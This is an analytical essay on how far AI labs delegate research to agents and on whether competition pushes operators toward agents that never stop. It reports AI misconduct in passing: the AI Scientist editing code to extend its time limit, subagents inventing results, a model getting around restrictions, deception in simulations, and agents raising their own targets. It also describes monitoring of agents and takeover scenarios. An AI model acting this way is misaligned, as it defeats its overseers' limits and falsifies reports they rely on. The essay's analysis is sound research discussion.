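Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried to automate nearly the whole research process in August 2024. Its AI Scientist started from a small working program in one area of machine learning. A language model proposed ideas, searched earlier papers to check that the ideas were new, changed the program, ran experiments and wrote up the results, at a cost of about $15 a paper. Another part of the system reviewed the finished paper.

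The AI Scientist chose its own questions within an area that people had picked. Its papers were weak, and Sakana acknowledged that the system sometimes made basic errors, such as misjudging which of two numbers was larger. When an experiment hit its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

A later version did better. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, an AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues consider this kind of evidence weak because peer review is so noisy. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a mediocre paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, someone who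 submits three such papers has a 58% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Letting an agent choose a research question requires little trust, since any language model can suggest a topic. A laboratory shows more trust if it spends substantial money and computing time on the question the agent chose.

### Autoresearch, a loop that improves one number

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small set of files that turns a coding agent into an overnight experimenter. It works at the level of improving a given measure. One file prepares the data and contains the test. A second, of about 630 lines, defines a small language model and trains it. The third, program.md, contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. skills.sh's *Autoresearch* sets out the loop:

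1. The agent reads the instructions and the training code.
2. It makes a change to the training code, such as a different learning rate (how far the model adjusts itself at each step).
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte. A lower score is better.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous code.
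6. It goes back to the second step.

Each run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. Because the time is fixed, a change that makes training faster can improve the score just as a better design can. The agent may edit only the training code, according to a guide by the software company Verdent, so it can't improve its score by making the test easier.

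The instructions also say "NEVER STOP". They tell the agent not to ask whether it should continue, because the person may be asleep, and to think harder if it runs out of ideas. The loop continues until a person interrupts it. An analyst cited in Fortune (2026) describes the file as including a stopping criterion, but the five-minute limit ends only an individual experiment.

Karpathy's brief is almost the reverse of the loose, easily satisfied ones that Andon Labs gave its shops. The autoresearch agent may change only one file, but it has no target score at which it can stop. The closest thing to a limit is a rule against keeping tiny improvements that make the code much more complicated, and that rule only excludes particular changes. The main risk is wasted electricity, since the loop trains a small model on one graphics processor.

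In one run described by Garry's List, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. Luck could account for some of them. If no change made a real difference and the scores varied at random, the first change would have a one-in-two chance of beating the starting score, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 83 changes, these chances add up to about four apparent improvements. Fifteen is well above that, so the agent probably found some real improvements.

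Fortune also reports that some critics thought Karpathy had done little more than rediscover an existing method. Programs that tune models automatically are much older than his agent, but they usually search a list of settings that a person has written, while the agent can rewrite the training code in any way. Karpathy said that program.md was "90% AI written", but he chose the measure, the time limit and the files the agent could edit.

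The same approach can serve alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly did better than a limited human comparison. They could work without constant guidance because people had already reduced the problem to a score, the strong model's performance after training. Many alignment questions have no such score. For example, there is no agreed measure of whether a model would behave the same way if it were certain that no one was watching.

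People still contribute a lot when the measure of success is fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model saved nearly half the time, but the task still took hours of human work.

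### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

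By that definition, the intern runs experiments and may improve measures it is given, but it doesn't choose what to study. It also needs a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says more complex tasks need more steering, so tasks that take days presumably need more still. These figures exclude tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier couldn't determine, and those tasks may well include the most open-ended ones.

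Researchers nevertheless delegate a large volume of work to agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. Researchers were also running more experiments each, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown as well.

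OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

That share is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured it in tokens. Agents could make important decisions and still produce very little planning text, since deciding to abandon a project takes only a handful of tokens and writing a program takes thousands. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, although it is the company's own account.

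OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says the system would advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision". It is unclear from this description whether the system would choose its own questions, because a supervisor could approve every project in advance or merely have the power to stop one.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The word suggests that Claude is in charge, but its definition is narrower. Anthropic uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. The levels that matter here are:

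| Level | Name or description | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Fully autonomous | Identifies the problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

At the "leads" level, a person still writes the prompt. The prompt might name an experiment, a measure or a question, so the level spans more than one row of the first table. The AI doesn't choose the problem until AL5, which Anthropic says Claude has not reached in any area it measured.

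More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August. If 26% was at AL4, people were still closely directing Claude in at least 64% of the work.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role changed. The index counts work as led by Claude only once Claude's role in it passes a threshold. If Claude was already close to that threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have produced the jump.

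Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses that the company's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Those records omit approaches that researchers settle on in spoken conversations but include nearly all of Claude's work, so the ratings could overstate Claude's part. Independent raters with access to the same records would help, though they would miss the same conversations.

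People see little of the detailed work that Anthropic's agents do. The company reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in a month with more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these went to a person. Supervision at this scale is mostly software checking actions while people set the tasks and look at results.

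People also choose which kinds of research to give agents. In one week of July, safety research used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

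### Agents given an unanswered question

Neither company's measures show how well an agent does when it has a question but no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that no longer resemble the data it was prepared for.

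Researchers gave the agents the research questions from their own papers, without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional graphics processors and full web access to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers, who had each spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' papers as reviewers.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on detecting changed data a 1.

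The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable draft.

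Both authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were disappointing. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

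The agents had access to AI reviewers, but the reviews didn't fix the papers. One reviewer, the agents' own, saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor ones. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer's rejections don't prove that it can recognise good research, because it never saw a good paper.

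Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agent stopped below the standard it had been asked to meet, so this isn't limited ambition as defined in the first section. The researchers gave it more time, but it didn't come up with a better idea.

To check whether the harness was at fault, the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They gave it a standing goal and restarted it whenever it stopped with money and time remaining. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its paper had many of the same faults. Keeping an agent working evidently doesn't make it better at choosing what to work on, though this was a single run.

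The researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

These findings may not generalise far. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had failed. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and stronger models have come out since. Still, both experts rejected the papers without hesitation, so a small bias in the grading would probably not have changed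 the verdict.

### A system for other sciences

Agents seem to have a similar weakness outside AI research. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, analyses scientific data in fields such as biology and materials science. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, which can be quite open-ended. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing data and reading papers, and writes a report that links its claims to code or published sources.

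Kosmos therefore answers a question it is given, with some freedom to choose smaller questions along the way. Its developers had independent scientists check a sample of statements from its reports, and 79% were judged accurate. About 86% of the statements based on data analysis held up, but only about 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. A scientist who uses Kosmos has to choose the data, set the objective and work out which interpretations to believe, which are the parts of the job that Kirgis's agents did worst.

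### Has anyone delegated the agenda?

The systems in this section fall on the scale roughly as follows:

| System | Most that people delegated | Who chose the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Improving a given measure | Karpathy |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks, such as running experiments | OpenAI's researchers |
| Claude at the "leads" level | Most of a task, which may be an experiment, a measure or a question | Anthropic's staff |
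| The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Answering a given question | The papers' authors |
| Kosmos | Answering a given question about a dataset | The scientist using it |
| The AI Scientist | Choosing a question within a set area | Sakana |

Only the AI Scientist chose its main question, and little depended on what it chose. At the companies that build the strongest models, people have delegated a large and growing share of the work to agents but still set the agenda themselves.

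The best outside evidence on this question comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that people remain in control and that most of the benefit comes from using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models.

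AI progress has been fast even though humans still set the research agenda. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest.

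Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If agents speed up 55% of the work twelvefold and leave the rest unchanged, overall work goes only about twice as fast. This is only an illustration, because METR's 1.9 figure compares two periods when the company was already using AI. The work that agents don't speed up could include choosing research directions, but also waiting for long training runs to finish.

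Agents may be getting better at choosing research directions. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's own research, the company's best model proposed a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the next step in a session is a much smaller choice than what to study for the next year, and a bad one does much less harm. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

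How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress requires open-ended research and how much comes from improving scores on well-chosen measures. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know. If improving scores is enough, a few people could set the targets while agents did nearly everything else, and progress could speed up a great deal without any agent choosing a research question.

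Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported setting aside computing time for agents to spend on projects they choose themselves.

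## Does the trend put pressure on agents of limited ambition?

The agents in shops, trading contests and research projects rarely did well enough to face the question of when to stop. If agents improve, operators will be able to choose between one that stops at a sufficient level and one that keeps going, and competition might push them towards the second. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Operators are giving agents wider briefs.
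2. Operators compare agents on wide briefs by their results.
3. An agent that stops at "enough" gets lower results than one that keeps going.
4. Operators and developers therefore select against agents that stop.

No published work seems to make exactly this argument. Its parts come from older arguments about other restraints on AI systems, and competition could remove one restraint but leave another in place.

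### Where the argument comes from

Some people hoped to make advanced AI safe by letting it give information but not act, as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern (2016) replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use such tools would lose to people who use agents. One reason is speed. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can't make the process more than twice as fast. Another reason is that a system that can choose its own actions, such as which data to examine next, often learns better than one that can't. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disaster might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there".

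Tools and agents differ in who acts, and either can maximise or satisfice (accept a good enough result). For example, a map program maximises when it picks the fastest route, while an agent satisfices when it books the first flight under $300. Gwern counts early stopping among the benefits of choosing one's actions. A trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often end after a fraction of the observations a fixed-size trial would need.

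In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives a hypothetical example of how competition could loosen control. A company's agent has written good advertisements from detailed descriptions for a year. The company realises that it could just ask for a new campaign, and by then it has stopped checking the output to save effort. Because the task is now vague, the company gives the agent access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose ground to those that do.

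Andon Labs took some of these steps in a different order. It gave Luna a debit card and the power to hire before any agent had a good record of running a shop.

In the same story, some companies replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule generally win because they have more options. This claim is about what an agent will do to succeed, and has little bearing on how much success it seeks. An agent under either rule could try to earn as much as possible or stop at $500. Support for the claim is also mixed so far, since the top scorer in Andon Labs' September 2026 simulation had no recorded lies.

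*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of competition to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. As AI replaces that work, people lose the income and bargaining power that let them steer. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that cede control, and employers stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI harder to do without.

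Agents of limited ambition might not prevent intense competition. Suppose every shop in a town runs an agent that stops at its monthly target, but each owner raises the target whenever a rival does better. Over a few years, the shops compete almost as hard as if nobody had set a target.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because human oversight puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage only once the agent does better without it. The agents in Andon Labs' shops had not reached that point, since staff had to keep correcting them.

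The three arguments predict that competition will remove different things:

| Argument | Restraint that competition removes | Could the agent still stop at "enough"? |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | A person who carries out or approves each action | Yes, if someone gives it a target |
| Hendrycks | Strict rules about how the agent may succeed | Yes, though it might cheat to get there |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Close human oversight of firms' decisions | Yes, but rivalry may keep raising the target |

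*Tools want to become agents* gives a further argument, which doesn't involve competition. If a tool is asked for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is one of those resources and perhaps the most powerful. The post was inspired by an earlier claim that "satisficers want to become maximisers". For a satisficing agent, handing its job to a maximiser could easily be good enough.

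This could undermine limited ambition even for an operator without rivals. A satisficer might accept such a plan, but that doesn't mean it would look for one. An agent with a ceiling as well as a floor, like the fruit buyer in the first section, would have a reason to reject the plan.

### Could bounded services do the work instead?

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most developed case against the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and AI can help develop new ones. He therefore sees little practical reason to build one powerful agent with broad, open-ended goals. Even a goal as broad as curing cancer breaks down into many research and management tasks, and law and institutional rules already require human oversight of some of them,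 including clinical work.

He also thinks competition would make bounded services more focused. If a system's job is to translate a document, any time it spends on something else is waste, which developers will remove when they optimise the system. In a market for such services, an agent that does more than the customer requested is at a disadvantage.

Drexler concedes that competition will push people to hand over decisions that AI makes better, especially where speed matters, as in missile defence and financial trading. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, because these leave time to think, and because an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options.

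Deciding how much is enough looks like a strategic decision of this kind. If an agent waits one hour each month for its owner to set a target, removing the owner saves about 0.14% of the month. In the trading example, removing the person saves half the time. Speed is therefore a strong reason for firms to stop approving every action, but almost no reason to stop setting targets.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that someone still has to combine the services. Complex tasks don't always divide neatly. To write the reply, for example, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. He also argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It may then merge the services into one system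 with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous, and Drexler lists "money-maximizers" among the particularly difficult problems.

Developers fixed the sequence of tasks in most of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, but Polsia lets an agent choose each night's work. Ngo was right that some people would let an agent choose its tasks. Choosing them requires broad knowledge and long runs, but not an unlimited goal. The agent gets such a goal only if its owner wants as much as possible of the product, which is most likely when the product is money.

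### A wide brief can have a finite target

The first premise is true of some operators. But goals have become more open-ended mostly by leaving the choice of means to the agent, and the argument requires goals that also don't specify what level of achievement is enough.

An agent can work toward an open-ended goal by pursuing one finite target after another, as the agent in Anthropic's office shop did with the sales targets its manager set. Employers have long used sales quotas this way, and an owner who wants more can raise the next one.

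Even if the quotas keep rising, the owner has a chance to review how the agent met the last one before setting the next. The owner loses that chance if the agent raises its own target, as the fundraising agents in AI Village did.

### How operators compare agents

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Some of it shows that operators care about results. The teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues chose models by trying the strongest ones available and seeing which worked best in their product. Of the survey respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents to ordinary software or human work.

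But the results they measure often favor agents that stop. In the same survey, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents gave higher productivity as a reason for using them. Teams commonly measured productivity by comparing how long an agent took to finish a job with how long the alternative took. An agent that has prepared a request to an insurer and then keeps improving it will look slower.

Many comparisons are also too imprecise to reveal a small difference in ambition. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with software or people doing the same work, and in 15 of the 20 interviews the team had no standard set of test cases. Most respondents (74%) relied on experts, operators or users to check outputs. These people can notice when an agent has done too much, but they also make mistakes, and Hendrycks warns that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful.

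A better model doesn't always replace an older one, either. Pan and colleagues found that an upgrade can break an agent whose prompts and tests depend on the old model's behavior, so some teams keep both models.

The premise fits benchmarks much better than it fits most businesses. Vending-Bench scores only the final balance, so a developer who trains a model to do well on it has a reason to discourage stopping early. A developer who trains on tasks that a program marks as passed or failed has no such reason, because further work after a pass doesn't raise the score.

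### When stopping costs money

The third premise holds only if the agent reaches the sufficient level with time left and can still get more, and if someone values the extra. The shops mostly failed the first condition. In much ordinary work, the extra has little or no value. A customer who wants a refund can't honestly gain from a second one, and developers have little use for over-engineered code.

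Which agent suits a customer can depend on the size of the customer's bill. In a hypothetical example, one agent cuts a firm's computing bill by 20% for $10 in model fees and stops, while another continues until it has cut 30%, for $60 in fees. A firm with a bill of $300 a year gains $30 a year from the extra saving, so it takes almost two years to recover the extra $50. A firm with a bill of $1 million a year gains $100,000 a year for the same extra $50.

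The second firm could have asked for 30% only if it had known 30% was possible. Operators often don't know what an agent can achieve, so any target they set in advance may be too low. This is probably the best commercial reason to prefer an agent that keeps going.

The firm can still use a stopping rule when nobody can predict the final amount saved. It could tell the agent to continue until the latest $10 in fees has saved less than $20 a year. That is a completion condition, since the agent can check whether it has been met. The rule works less well when progress is uneven, because an agent might stop just before a large improvement. It also ignores effects that don't appear on the bill, such as harm to a supplier.

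### Would agents that stop die out?

Agents that stop won't necessarily become rarer, even if stopping lowers their scores. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

One of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished early, which suggests that agents vary in when they stop.

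It is less certain that each generation of models resembles the last. Hendrycks argues that developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch, so traits can carry over. Yet deception by Anthropic's models in Andon Labs' simulations appeared and disappeared from one release to the next. If limited ambition changes as easily, a developer's latest training choices matter more than a long history of selection.

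Developers could offset this pressure by retraining a small share of agents. Suppose operators run 50 agents that stop at "enough" and 50 that don't, and the second group spreads 10% faster. The next generation has 50 agents that stop and 55 that don't, so the share that stops falls from 50% to 47.6%. If nothing else changes, it falls to about 28% after ten generations. But if developers retrain just 5% of the faster-spreading group to stop, the share after one generation is 50.2%. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites for his argument, separates the effect of how widely the carriers of a trait spread from the effect of how the trait changes between generations.

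Developers may not want to make that correction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that models tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. OpenAI's long-horizon model fits that description, since it often kept trying when it met a restriction.

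However, that model was persistent in pursuing goals it had not yet reached. An agent could be just as persistent until it has made $5,000 and then stop. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for such persistence, but much less reason to pay for an agent that ignores a stated limit, because they can always set a higher one.

The argument seems to me wrong as a general claim because it treats "enough" as a fixed trait of the agent. With standing goals, an operator can override a model that stops too early without replacing it. Competition will probably work against agents that insist on their own modest idea of enough, but it could favour agents that stop exactly where the operator tells them to.

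### What pulls operators each way

Competition is only one influence on how much operators delegate. The others pull in both directions:

| Direction | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider goals | Less supervision | In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 72% of practitioners with deployed agents wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. |
| Wider goals | Better models | Anthropic's staff intervened less often in late 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. |
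| Wider goals | Pricing by results | Polsia takes a fifth of its customers' revenue, so it earns more when their agents sell more. |
| Narrower goals | Errors | In the same survey, 38% of practitioners put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first among their development priorities. |
| Narrower goals | Harm to others | AI Digest told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email after recipients complained. |
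| Narrower goals | Legal responsibility | Claudius and its manager were ready to agree an illegal onion contract until an Anthropic employee told them about the law. |
| Narrower goals | Agents leaving their scope | OpenAI paused internal access to its long-horizon model after the model got around restrictions. |

The evidence on pricing and law is the thinnest. The pricing evidence comes from a single company, Polsia. The onion contract shows that an agent can create a legal risk, but it doesn't show that operators narrow their briefs because of it. In the survey, 17% of practitioners put compliance first and 3% put governance first.

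The reasons for caution mostly lead operators to restrict how agents pursue their goals. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents read-only access, or tested the agents' changes in a sandbox before applying them to live systems. An operator could take these precautions and still ask an agent for as much profit as possible. As a developer, Anthropic describes a search for guardrails general enough to cover agents' odd behaviour but not so restrictive that they "hold back the model's economic potential".

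### A break-even example

Suppose an operator can choose between two agents (the figures are invented). The maximising agent earns $3,000 a month more than the limited one, but it also adds to the chance of a $50,000 harm, such as a dishonest deal that ruins a supplier. Write G for the extra profit, H for the harm, s for the share of the harm that the operator pays, and p for the added chance of harm in a month. An operator who cares only about average profit prefers the maximising agent when:

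p < G ÷ (s × H)

If the operator pays for the whole harm, the break-even chance is 3,000 ÷ 50,000, or 6%. If the operator pays only a fifth, it is 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 30%.

Between 6% and 30%, the operator gains from a choice that makes people as a whole worse off. At 10%, for example, the average harm is $5,000 a month. The operator pays $1,000 of that, and everyone else bears the other $4,000. Since the operator also keeps $3,000 in extra profit, it comes out $2,000 ahead.

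The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even if the operator pays everything | Break-even if the operator pays a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 30% |
| A higher target for the limited agent cuts the gap to $1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| The harm is $200,000 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| The gap is $12,000 | 24% | None: the operator always prefers the maximising agent |

The operator partly controls the size of the gap, because it sets the limited agent's target. Courts and contracts largely determine what share of the harm the operator pays. Bankruptcy can also reduce that share, since a company with only $10,000 in assets can't pay more than a fifth of a $50,000 harm, whatever the law requires. But an owner who dreads losing the business may reject a gamble that is profitable on average.

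The example also assumes that the maximising agent is more dangerous. That may be false if the limited agent often falls short of its target, because an agent just below its target can have a reason to gamble. In that case p could be zero or negative, and the operator would prefer the maximising agent on both counts.

The operator also has to know p, and a short trial won't reveal it. If the added chance of harm is 10% a month, 73% of three-month trials will pass without any added harm (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In those trials the operator sees an extra $9,000 and no reason to worry. Even an operator who would pay for the whole harm, and so ought to reject the maximising agent, may well choose it. Operators who select agents by visible results can therefore favour risky ones without deciding that the risk is worth taking. Sharing accident records would help, because 100 operators would together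 see about ten such harms in the first month.

### Three forecasts that could fail

If competition works against limited ambition, operators who give agents wide briefs should increasingly ask for as much as possible or not say how much is enough. Researchers could test this by sorting random samples of wide briefs from 2026 and 2028 into the same categories. The forecast is wrong if the share of briefs that state a sufficient amount or a completion condition stays the same or rises. The samples should cover the same kinds of work, because a boom in trading agents could lower that share even if no operator changed how it writes briefs.

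The argument also implies that operators will abandon agents that stop. A company that sells agents could test this by randomly giving some willing customers a version that stops at the customer's stated target and others a version that continues past it. If the argument is right, fewer customers in the first group will renew after six months. Equal or higher renewals in that group would count against it, provided the trial was large enough. The company would need roughly 360 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 70% to 60%. It should count only agents that reach their targets, because the two versions behave the same until then. It should also record any harm to outsiders.

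Finally, models trained to earn more should become worse at stopping. Andon Labs could test this by giving successive models the capped brief suggested earlier, in which $5,000 is enough, and recording what each one does after reaching that amount. It would have to keep the harness and the target the same and run each model many times. If models with higher scores on the ordinary benchmark stop at $5,000 at least as reliably as their predecessors, training for profit has not made them worse at stopping when told.
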